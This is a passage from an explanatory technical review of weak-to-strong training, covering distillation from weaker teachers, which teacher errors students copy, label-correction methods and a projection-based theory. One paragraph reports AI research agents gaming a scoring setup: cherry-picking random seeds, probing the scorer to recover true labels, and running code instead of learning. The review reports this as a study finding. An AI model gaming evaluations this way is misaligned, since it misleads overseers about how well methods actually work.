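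Du and colleagues' simplest example has one parameter, $\theta$. The main loss is $(\theta-10)^2$, and the auxiliary loss, which stands in for the teacher, is $\theta^2$. Minimising their sum gives $\theta = 5$, halfway between the two minima. Under the switching rule, training that starts at $-20$ uses both gradients until $\theta$ reaches 0, because both push it upwards. Beyond 0, the auxiliary gradient points back towards 0, so the rule drops it and $\theta$ continues to 10. Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the method reaches a local minimum of the main loss. They do not prove that it does so faster than training without a teacher, and they give examples in which it is slower.

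Du and colleagues also tested the rule on a teacher with a known systematic error. The teacher learned to move around a small grid that contained rewards of 5 and 10 points. They then removed the 10-point rewards, so the teacher's routes to them now ended at empty squares, and trained students on the altered grid. They repeated this on 1,000 grids. After 10,000 training steps, students that only copied the teacher earned nothing on average. Students trained on reward alone earned slightly more than 1 point, and students trained by adding the imitation and reward gradients at every step earned about 1. Students trained with the switching rule earned about 3. The rule let students learn from the teacher how to move around the grid without being tied to its obsolete routes. The experiment measured points but not how often students still walked to an empty square.

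In the video game Breakout, the teacher's training had stopped early. With a fixed imitation weight, the student learned quickly at first but then plateaued well below reward-only training. A version of the switching method also started fast but kept improving. When the grid teacher was perfect, however, adding the gradients worked better than switching, because the reward gradient is a noisy estimate and the switching rule sometimes discarded good advice.

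The method makes one decision for a whole update, so individual flaws can pass through along with good advice. Suppose the maths tutor is right on 90 questions in a batch of 100 and makes its percentage mistake on the other 10. The imitation and reward gradients will probably agree overall, so the method applies the imitation gradient with the 10 mistakes included. Training should eventually correct those mistakes, because they lower the reward and the method ends at a minimum of the reward objective. But nothing in the reward gradient opposes the tutor's textbook habit, so the student can pick it up at every update where the tutor's other advice is good.

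### Weak teachers in pretraining

Language models get most of their knowledge from *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Here the text takes the place of the reward as the goal that can contradict the teacher. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, add a teacher with the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\times H(\text{text},\text{student}) \;+\; \alpha\times \mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student}),$$

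where the imitation weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant, both parts are cross-entropies, so together they act like one cross-entropy with a blended label. If token $a$ follows a given passage with frequency $p(a)$ in real text and the teacher gives it probability $q(a)$, the best student has

$$\pi^*(a) = (1-\alpha)\,p(a) + \alpha\,q(a).$$

A fraction $\alpha$ of every teacher error survives in the best student, whatever kind of error it is. Suppose the answer to the percentage question in real text is always right, and the teacher gives the wrong answer with probability 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the best student gives the wrong answer with probability 0.18. At $\alpha = 0.6$, that probability is 0.54, so the wrong answer is the student's most likely one.

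This formula assumes unlimited data, in which case a weak teacher can only do harm. When data is limited, a weak teacher can help, probably because its information, though biased, is much less noisy than the text. The text shows only one next token at each position, while the teacher gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Lu and Liu found that even a teacher of the same size as the student, trained for the same amount but with a different random seed, improved the student on every measure they used.

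The 24 teachers had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. The experiments covered six imitation weights from 0.2 to 1 for each teacher. The baseline was an identical student trained without a teacher. The table covers teachers that had less training than the student, fewer parameters, or both. It shows percentage changes from the baseline, and positive numbers are improvements. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

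| Teacher's parameters and training tokens | Perplexity, text like the training data | Perplexity, other text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks | Perplexity, other text, pure imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 10 billion | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 | −146.5 |
| 0.7 billion, 30 billion | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.3 | −44.3 |
| 0.7 billion, 50 billion | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 | −28.5 |
| 1.7 billion, 10 billion | −1.4 | −1.1 | −0.4 | −65.1 |
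| 1.7 billion, 30 billion | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.4 | −13.8 |

The first three columns of results use a weight of 0.2, which was the best of the six weights tested for all five teachers. The last column uses a weight of 1, so the student learned from the teacher alone, and all five teachers seriously harmed it. Even at 0.2, the two teachers trained on 10 billion tokens made the student worse on every measure. A weight below 0.2 might have done less harm, but Lu and Liu did not try one. Stronger teachers generally worked best at higher weights.

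The benchmark gains are small. An improvement of 1.3% on an accuracy of about 40% is half a percentage point, and Lu and Liu note that the benchmark results vary more than the others. A teacher could also raise the student's benchmark accuracy while making it worse at predicting text like its training data. The benchmarks are all multiple choice, and scores depend only on which option the model gives the highest probability. A student can give a wrong answer 18% probability and still get full marks, but that probability raises its perplexity. This difference in scoring can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity on other kinds of text often improved.

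Imitation did more harm on familiar text when the student was stronger relative to the teacher. Lu and Liu used the same 0.7-billion-parameter teacher to train students of three sizes, each on 50 billion tokens. Even at the best imitation weight, perplexity worsened by 0.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, 1.8% for the 3.8-billion-parameter student and 3.2% for the 8-billion-parameter student. A stronger student makes fewer errors that the teacher can correct, while the teacher's own errors stay the same.

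### Matching a weaker teacher in reasoning models

Several 2026 experiments use on-policy distillation on models that solve maths problems step by step. In its pure form, this method uses no reward and trains the student only to match the teacher. Park and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 4-billion-parameter model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. On two sets of competition problems, the student rose above its teacher after 30 updates and then fell back to about the teacher's level. They suspect that the early peak came partly from longer answers, which may have triggered a reasoning mode built into this family of models. When they repeated the experiment with versions of the models less prone to this effect, the student scored 20.48 averaged over training, compared with 20.50 for its teacher.

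Those students all began below their teachers, but *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* includes one test on which the student began slightly ahead. On IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions, the student scored 26.3 before training and the teacher scored 26.0. After the student had matched the teacher on maths problems, it scored 25.9. The drop is in the expected direction but far too small to prove much. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same student improved from 38.9 to 54.4, overtaking its teacher's 51.8. Matching a teacher on maths therefore does not always limit a student to the teacher's level in other subjects.

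The imitation weight can also vary within a single answer. The further the student's text departs from what the teacher would have written, the less reliable the teacher's guidance becomes. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, tried using the teacher only on the early part of each answer. When they limited this part to a quarter of the maximum length, the student averaged 55.0 on three maths tests, against 54.8 with full answers, and training took 10.2 hours instead of 29.7. The teachers were not weaker than the students, so the study does not show which of a weak teacher's flaws the shorter limit would keep out.

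### Using the teacher's direction of change

Park and colleagues avoid an imitation term by enlarging part of the student's own reward gradient. Their method, On-Policy Reverse Distillation, has four steps:

1. The student writes eight attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. The rewards give an ordinary reinforcement-learning gradient for the student's logits at each token.
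2. At the same points in the student's text, two versions of the teacher compute their own logits, one from before the teacher's reinforcement learning and one from after it. Subtracting the old logits from the new ones gives the direction in which that training moved the teacher. The method keeps this direction and discards its length.
3. The method splits the student's gradient into a part that lies along the teacher's direction and a part at right angles to it.
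4. It multiplies the part along the teacher's direction by 1.5 (in most of the experiments) and leaves the other part alone.

In two dimensions, suppose the teacher's direction is (1, 0). If the reward gives the student a gradient of (2, 3), the new gradient is (3, 3), and the student moves faster in the teacher's direction. If the reward gives a gradient of (−2, 3), the new one is (−3, 3), and the student moves away from the teacher faster.

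In maths, the amplification of moves away from the teacher rises from zero to full strength over the first 30 updates. Early in training, even an attempt with the right final answer can contain many bad steps, and the reward gradient reinforces them too. When Park and colleagues amplified only the moves away from the teacher, accuracy quickly fell almost to zero.

The guarantee that the enlarged gradient does not shift the optimum applies only to the logits of a fixed answer. Park and colleagues point out that it may not hold for the network's parameters, where the effects of different tokens can cancel.

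They compared the method with three others from the same starting point. One used reward alone, one was pure matching, and one added an imitation term to the reward and reduced its weight to zero early in training. In maths, this last weight fell from 0.005 to zero over the first 30 of 150 updates. (The 0.005 can't be compared with the weight of 1 in kickstarting, because the losses are on different scales.)

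| | Teacher | Student before training | Reward only | Pure matching | Reward and falling imitation weight | On-Policy Reverse Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 38.66 | 25.98 | 39.38 | 39.44 | 43.99 | 51.91 |
| Logic and puzzles | 44.65 | 5.04 | 41.81 | 42.83 | 44.38 | 55.18 |
| Programming | 38.15 | 27.71 | 35.76 | 38.46 | 36.33 | 40.13 |
| Visual tool use | 67.74 | 54.83 | 64.35 | 65.57 | 64.67 | 67.50 |

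Each trained student's score is an average over five checkpoints spaced evenly through training, so it depends on how fast the student learns as well as on its final result. In visual tool use, for example, the new method's average is just below the teacher's score, but its final checkpoint scored 70.03. In maths, part of the new method's 12-point lead over reward-only training comes from its scores rising earlier. Resampling the answers changed the maths averages by only about 0.3 points, so luck in the evaluation cannot explain the lead. However, each method had only one training run per task, and a second run might have given a somewhat different lead.

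*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* describes a rival method, which also uses the difference between two weak models but turns it into something for the student to match. It adds the difference to the logits of the student's starting version. In terms of probabilities, the result is a *proxy teacher* with

$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(a)\left(\frac{q_{\text{after}}(a)}{q_{\text{before}}(a)}\right)^{c},$$

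where $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$ are the weak model before and after its reinforcement learning, and $c$ sets the strength of the change.

The method can filter out flaws that the weak model had before its latest training, but it passes on flaws that the model acquired in that training. If the weak model made the percentage mistake 90% of the time both before and after training, the ratio is 1, and the proxy teacher makes the mistake exactly as often as the student already did. If training instead raised the weak model's rate of recommending the textbook from 10% of answers to 50%, it multiplied the odds by nine. With $c = 1$, the proxy teacher's odds are then nine times the student's, so a student that recommended the book in 10% of its answers would learn to do so in 50%.

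In maths, this method raised a student from 17.0 to 51.8 using a teacher that scored 48.8, while pure matching raised it to 46.5. In programming, the student reached 60.9, which was better than pure matching but below the teacher's 61.5. The two weak models need not be versions of the same model. The difference between two models that scored 14.9 and 1.7 in maths raised the student from 17.0 to 23.0.

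Park and colleagues also ran the rival method, the proxy teacher, with its published settings on one maths test and two kinds of puzzle. It averaged 49.22 over training, against 60.81 for On-Policy Reverse Distillation and 44.00 for the teacher. However, On-Policy Reverse Distillation relies on a program that checks the student's answers. The proxy teacher doesn't need one, so it can train a student on problems that can't be checked automatically.

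### Habits that scores do not measure

In one of Park and colleagues' puzzle experiments, a habit of the teacher held back a student that had already surpassed the teacher. On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, the teacher's answers had become much shorter early in its reinforcement learning. The change from its old version to its new one therefore included a strong push towards short answers, which the method amplified in the student. The student's answers shrank quickly and its accuracy stopped at 52.5%, above the teacher's 46% but below what reward-only training achieved.

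Park and colleagues then replaced the old version of the teacher with one from update 30, when its answers were already short. This removed most of the change in length from the direction, and the student reached 89.5%. It also removed whatever else the teacher had learned in its first 30 updates, so length may not be the only cause. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern on a second puzzle.

They also compared writing style directly. They took 16 answers to each of 30 competition problems and measured 101 features, such as the frequency of connectives, modal verbs and pronouns, punctuation, and sentence and paragraph length. They then scored whether each student's style was closer to the weak teacher's or to that of a control student trained on reward alone. Positive scores are closer to the control and negative scores are closer to the teacher.

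| | After 30 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pure matching | +0.135 | −0.190 |
| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | +0.316 | +0.447 |

The student trained by pure matching kept moving towards the teacher's style long after its score had levelled off at the teacher's. By the end, it was closer to the teacher than to the control in all five groups of features. The other student stayed closer to the control in all five throughout. This is good evidence that a teacher can speed up training without passing on its general writing style. However, an average over 101 features could still hide one inherited habit, and these features measure ordinary style rather than flaws.

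Otherwise, these studies report only scores. Schmitt and colleagues' best student beat its teacher by 21 points, but nobody checked whether its remaining failures were also the teacher's. The style comparison also left out the student whose imitation weight fell to zero, the most useful case for this question. That student learned from the teacher for 30 updates, then trained on reward alone for 120. If its style was still closer to the teacher's at the end, habits can persist after the imitation term is gone, as the mathematics of reward-only training suggests they might.

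## Which wrong labels a strong model copies

When a weak model supplies all the labels, the student can correct its mistakes only by using what it learned in pretraining. A student that fitted the labels perfectly would repeat every mistake in them and recover none of the performance gap. Students usually recover some of the gap, and how much depends on both the number and the kind of mistakes in the labels.

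### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. For each task, they trained a small model on true labels for half of the data and used it to label the other half. They then trained a larger model on those labels and a control model of the same size on true labels.

They tried three kinds of task. The first used 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they turned into yes/no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. In the third, the model saw two chatbot replies and predicted which one a human rater had preferred. Developers use models trained on such preferences, called *reward models*, to supply the reward in later training.

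Students surpassed their teachers by widely varying amounts. On the language datasets, they recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the teacher was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, students could recover more than 40% when they were close in size to their teachers, but they recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers. On the preference data, they usually recovered about 10%.

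The language results may make the students look better than they are, because their pretraining text probably contained similar questions with human answers. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a test with images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a newer model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, its student 64.2%, and the same model trained on true labels 74.9%. The student therefore closed about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the model trained on true labels.

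### Evidence that students copy mistakes

Students often agreed with more of their teacher's labels than were correct, so they must have agreed with some wrong ones. For example, if a teacher labels 70 out of 100 questions correctly and the student agrees with 80 of its labels, at least 10 of those 80 are wrong.

Agreement alone doesn't prove copying, though, because two models that both get a yes/no question wrong always give the same answer, and a control student would share some of these errors too. Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first, then fell with further training on the teacher's labels. On the language datasets, stopping each run at its best point would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but a developer without true labels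 can't easily tell when to stop. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses small neural networks mathematically and finds a similar sequence when data is plentiful, with the student correcting labels early on and overtraining sometimes undoing the gain.

Larger students agreed less with the teacher's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors. This is partly to be expected, since larger models know more of the answers. Burns and colleagues also suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting another model's mistakes, at least with limited data.

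A student that repeats a mistake may still have the information needed to avoid it. On some of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels, froze them, and then used true labels to fit a linear classifier to their *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally. This classifier was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the students themselves, while full training on true labels reached 82%. The same kind of classifier reached only 72% on students that had not trained on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract. A modest set of true labels might therefore be enough to remove many copied errors.

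### Equal error rates, different errors

Burns and colleagues made artificial teachers to find out which mistakes students copy. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations on a set of science questions. The teacher was a linear classifier that used only some of these activations, and the student was a linear classifier that used more of them. The student could reproduce the teacher exactly by ignoring the extra activations. It barely improved on the teacher, and it agreed with the teacher's labels much more often than those labels were right.

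The student then trained on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the earlier error rate. This time the student became far more accurate than its labels. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels on any large group of similar questions are still right, and a student that learns the majority pattern learns the right answer.

A third version combined the two. The teacher used 300 of the numbers, and random flips then added errors to its labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the teacher was before the flips. It had removed the random errors but corrected few of the systematic ones. The models are very simple, but the experiment separates the two kinds of error more cleanly than anything done with full language models.

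Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned full language models on the yes/no datasets with several sets of wrong labels. Every set had the same error rate as a real weak model, but the errors fell on different questions:

- random ones
- the longest ones
- the shortest ones
- those on which the control student was least confident
- those on which the control student was confidently right.

The performance gap recovered varied widely between these sets. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the student learned to copy the errors very quickly. When the errors were random, its accuracy often kept improving throughout training. The results for a real small model's mistakes fell between these two, and students often improved for a while before starting to copy the mistakes. The maths tutor that gets long questions wrong would therefore be a worse teacher than one that makes as many mistakes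 at random.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

Burns and colleagues tried to stop the copying with an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. Let $q$ be the teacher's soft label, $\pi$ the student's probabilities and $\hat\pi$ the student's current answer turned into a hard label. With $H$ as the cross-entropy, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,H(q,\pi) \;+\; \alpha\,H(\hat\pi,\pi).$$

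Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's own answer, so the imitation weight is $1-\alpha$. Over the first 20% of training, the weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The student's answer counts as "yes" if its probability is above a threshold, which the method adjusts so that half the answers in each batch are "yes".

As in Lu and Liu's pretraining loss, the two parts act like a single cross-entropy with the blended label $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha\hat\pi$. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the student currently favours the right one. In ordinary training, the target for the right answer is 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target rises to $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.8$, so the student keeps its answer.

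The same arithmetic can entrench the student's own mistakes. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the student favours the wrong one, the target for the right answer is only $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the blended label never favours the teacher's answer over the student's, however confident the teacher is. For the largest students, $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. After that, the teacher can change an answer only indirectly, through what the student learns from other questions or through a shift in the threshold. A mistake the student makes on every question of a certain kind is especially hard to correct, because the blended labels on all of them support it.

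The method therefore works best when the student is usually right in a disagreement. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the fall in agreement between student and teacher was on questions the teacher had got wrong. When the student was only a little stronger than the teacher, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. If a teacher scores 70%, its student scores 72%, and they disagree on 20 of 100 questions, the student is right on 11 of these and the teacher on 9. There is then little reason to side with the student.

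### Are human mistakes easier to copy?

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a future model may be very good at predicting people's answers, including the wrong ones. Pretraining does not prepare a model in the same way to predict the mistakes of a particular small model.

In an extreme test, every question included an added sentence that gave the teacher's verdict and asked for the student's opinion. The student could imitate the teacher perfectly by repeating the verdict. Ordinary training recovered 0.2% of the gap, down from about 20% on the original questions. With the confidence loss, the average recovery fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although the student still made real gains on several tasks.

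This shows that easy imitation can remove nearly all of the student's advantage, but real students have to predict a human rater's verdict because the question doesn't contain it. That should be easy when many people make the same mistake for a visible reason, such as a preference for longer replies. The experiment with errors on the longest questions suggests that students would learn such a bias quickly. Mistakes caused by a rater's occasional lapse of attention are much harder to predict and should affect the student more like random errors.

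Some indirect evidence suggests the opposite. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on solutions to competition maths problems. At the start of training, the model predicted human-written solutions less well than solutions from a larger model. It also learned less from the human solutions, with a best score of 17% against 23%. However, the human solutions were correct and the larger model belonged to the same family as the student, so the result mostly reflects familiar wording. A student that predicts a person's phrasing badly may still predict their wrong answers well.

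A direct test would train identical students separately on human labels and small-model labels, with equal error rates on the same questions. Burns and colleagues suggest a similar test as future work, with schoolchildren as the teachers. Until someone runs one, the warning seems well supported for shared human biases but much less supported for other human errors.

### Correcting the labels before training

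Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong training. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for a further five days and recovered 0.97, for about $18,000.

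Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explain several of the agents' methods. One of them, which recovered 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and corrects its labels accordingly. It is a form of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a statistical technique that alternates between estimating hidden quantities, here the true labels, and refitting a model to those estimates. The steps are:

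1. Before any training, ask the student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Its average preference gives a first estimate of the true label, called the *prior*.
2. For each example, record the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference changes with the wording, and whether teacher and student agree.
3. From these records, estimate how often the teacher picks reply A when A really is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. The method uses no true labels. It chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
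4. Combine the prior with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule. The result is a new soft label, called the *posterior*, which the method then sharpens where it is confident and softens where it is not.
5. Train the student on the new labels, use its improved predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again, and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

Suppose the student's prior gives reply A a probability of 0.7, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on examples like this, the posterior for A is

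$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = 0.21,$$

so the label stays B. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.61 and the label changes to A. The method can therefore correct systematic errors as well as random ones, as long as the student leans the right way and the records reveal where the teacher is unreliable.

Combining the student's prior with the teacher's label can't correct a mistake that both models share. Suppose the correct answer is A, but the student's prior for B is 0.7. If a teacher with an estimated reliability of 90% also picks B, the new label gives B a probability of 0.95. The student then trains on the shared mistake with more confidence than either model alone justified.

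Overlap Density, another of the agents' methods, recovered 0.75 by discarding half of the examples. It gives priority to examples whose weak label is predictable from the student's activations and matches the labels of similar examples. This should remove many random errors, but it could keep systematic errors, which are also predictable and shared by similar examples.

Other filters need an outside check. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network on a limited set of true labels to predict which weak labels are reliable. Students trained on the trusted labels matched or sometimes beat students trained on true ones. *SwS* (2025) uses reference answers from a generally weaker teacher and removes problems on which the student and teacher consistently disagree. The student improved after training on the rest. This filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes, but also any problem that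 the teacher gets right and the student never does.

### How far the automated results carry over

A recovery of 0.97 leaves little room for extra errors, but several things make that figure hard to interpret. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues found that some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On coding problems, some ran the code instead of learning from the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

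The researchers then tried two of the best methods on other tasks, with some retuning. The top method recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking maths answers but only 0.47 in checking code, which was still about twice the human-tuned result. The second recovered 0.75 in maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy use of the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code. A method that relies more on the student's predictions than on the teacher's labels is a bad choice for tasks the student knows little about.

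The EM method had a similar problem on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. It raised the score on a test of chat preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a single-token choice between A and B was too crude a way to elicit those preferences, and that letting the model reason first might work better. So far, near-complete recovery has been shown only for one pair of small models, on the tasks where the agents developed or retuned their methods.

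### Learning from wrong solutions

A worked solution gives the student far more to copy than a label does. It may contain many correct steps and one mistake that makes the final answer wrong. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* tests students trained on solutions written by smaller models. These teachers, unlike the students, had been trained with reinforcement learning on maths. The table shows average scores on five tests of maths and science.

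| Student and teacher (billions of parameters) | Teacher | Student before training | After wrong solutions only | After all solutions | After right solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1.5 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| 14 and 7 | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| 32 and 14 | 54.7 | 38.9 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

Even solutions that all ended in a wrong answer improved every student by at least 13 points, and two of the three students overtook their teachers. Solutions with right answers were better by 3 to 7 points. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because each teacher wrote one solution per problem, so the wrong ones came from different, probably harder, problems.

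Part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Before training, the smallest student scored 14% on a set of four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25%. It was presumably failing to answer in the expected format, which it could learn just as well from wrong solutions as from right ones.

Training on solutions written by a very weak teacher, with 0.5 billion parameters, lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score on a standard maths test from 60.2 to 52.0. The student still scored far above its teacher's 32.2, so comparing only the two models would have missed the harm. Training only on the teacher's correct solutions instead raised the student's score to 69.2. Filtering this way requires knowing the correct answers, but nobody has to write out correct solutions.

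Students do not seem to memorise the particular wrong answers they are trained on. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. They trained one set of students on the 22,222 right solutions and another on the 25,778 wrong ones. The students trained on wrong solutions improved 94.7% as much on maths tests as those trained on right ones. They also tested students on the training problems themselves, where one student's score rose from about 13% to 36.4% when trained on right solutions and to 34.6% when trained on wrong ones.

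If the student had simply learned the wrong answers, its score on those problems should have fallen. It may still have copied some errors, because accuracy doesn't measure whether its remaining wrong answers match those in its training data. The teacher was also competent and not clearly weaker than the students, and Yu and colleagues note that many of its wrong solutions were nearly right. In one, the teacher started a product at the second term instead of the first but got everything else right.

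### Wrong content and broken structure

The difference between a slip and a broken argument may explain why one teacher's wrong solutions help while another's solutions do harm. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct solutions from a strong reasoning model, damaged them in several controlled ways, and trained a student on each altered version. For one comparison, they used the same number of solutions with wrong final answers. The scores are averages over four maths tests.

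| Training solutions | Student's score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Training on solutions with wrong final answers or scrambled numbers lowered the student's score by only a few points. Shuffling the order of the steps removed the whole benefit of training, and deleting or inserting steps left the student worse than before training. The small differences are uncertain, since 2.5 of the 3.2 points separating correct from wrong solutions come from three questions on a single 30-question exam. The drops from deleting or inserting steps are too large for a few questions to explain.

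The results for digits fit the pattern of random errors. When 70% of digits are random, the original digit still appears about 37% of the time, because a random replacement sometimes matches it, while each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common, and the student's score falls to 2.7. This is far below its starting score, so a student can unlearn arithmetic it already knew.

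The effect of wrong content also depends on the task. Chandra and colleagues trained students on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A 2-billion-parameter student solved 16% of puzzles after training on failed solutions and 36% after training on successful ones. Two other students showed a similar gap. A failed Countdown solution is a search that never found the right combination, so it lacks the main thing the student needs to learn. In a long maths solution with an arithmetic slip, by contrast, most of the method can still be correct.

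Failed attempts can be useful outside maths too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved strong agents' performance on interactive tasks using records of a weak model's actions, including its failures. Their method organises these attempts into a tree and searches it for better choices, so the student does more than imitate the failures.

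### Bad reasoning behind right answers

These studies all score final answers, so they could miss faults that a student has copied into its reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in solutions to artificial school maths problems, where a program can check every step. They trained small models from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge that could correct the training solutions. A program wrote those solutions, not a weaker teacher, but the experiment still shows which faults pass from the training text to a student.

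Students trained on solutions with 10% of the text shuffled answered 99.9% of familiar problems correctly, almost the same as students trained on clean solutions. On the hardest problems they scored 60.1%, compared with 58.0% for the clean-solution group. But none of their written solutions passed the checker. Students trained on solutions with unnecessary steps also wrote unnecessary steps.

The clean version, which serves as the control, also gave invalid solutions for 31.6% of its right answers on the hardest problems, so flawed training text is not the only source of bad reasoning. Flawed text does explain why the other students' solutions failed even on easy problems, where the clean version's solutions were nearly always valid.

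More serious damage showed up only on unfamiliar problems. Puduppully and colleagues trained another set of students on solutions that belonged to different problems. These students got 82% of familiar problems right, mostly because they could solve the short ones. On problems longer than any in training, they scored about 17%, little better than always answering zero. Valmeekam and Palod (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found the opposite on problems with a formal solver, where students generalised better after training on unrelated reasoning than on correct reasoning. So the effect on new problems seems to depend on the task.

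Valmeekam and Palod also continued training with reinforcement learning. The students' answers became more accurate, but their written reasoning became no more valid. Rewarding right answers does little to correct invalid reasoning that already leads to them.

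## Why some errors pass to the student and others do not

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students quickly learned to copy errors on the longest questions but often kept improving when the errors were random. A simple geometric theory can explain the difference. It treats the teacher's errors as a pattern across many inputs and predicts that the student copies only the part of the pattern it can represent.

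### Errors as patterns

Suppose the maths tutor marks four solutions that each deserve 6 out of 10. It adds 1 point for a long solution and takes off 1 for a short one, and it adds 2 points for neat work and takes off 2 for untidy work. Two student models learn from these marks. The first can use only length, and the second only neatness. Training minimises the *squared loss*, the average squared difference from the tutor's marks, so each student gives every solution the tutor's average mark for its group, which is long or short for the first student and neat or untidy for the second.

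| Solution | Deserved mark | Tutor | Student that sees length | Student that sees neatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, neat | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Long, untidy | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Short, neat | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Short, untidy | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The tutor's errors, (3, −1, 1, −3), are the length pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) plus twice the neatness pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). Because the two patterns are at right angles, the tutor's mean squared error is the sum of their squared coefficients, 1² + 2² = 5. The student given only length inherits 1 of this 5, and the student given only neatness inherits 4.

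In general, let $f$ be the true answers and $g = f + e$ the teacher's, so $e$ is the teacher's error. If the functions a student can represent form a linear space, squared loss leads it to the point in that space closest to $g$. This point is the *projection* of $g$, written $Pg$. When the true answers lie inside the space, $Pf = f$, and the student learns

$$Pg = f + Pe.$$

The student's error is $Pe$, the part of the teacher's error inside its space.

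Random errors mostly disappear because they spread over all possible patterns, and a student can represent only some of those patterns. If the tutor marks 1,000 solutions with independent random errors of the same typical size, a student with 10 adjustable numbers keeps on average 1% (10/1,000) of the squared error. But a bias towards long solutions passes in full to any student that can represent length, however many solutions the tutor marks.

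Extra capacity can therefore make a student worse. A student that saw both length and neatness would reproduce all of the tutor's marks and have a squared error of 5. On this account, a strong model surpasses its teacher when its pretrained features make the truth easy to represent and the teacher's mistakes hard to represent.

### When disagreement measures improvement

The student that sees only length differs from the tutor by 2 points on every solution, so their average squared disagreement is 4. That is exactly how much better the student is than the tutor (5 − 1). For the student that sees only neatness, both numbers are 1. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this result. They call the disagreement the *misfit* and make three assumptions:

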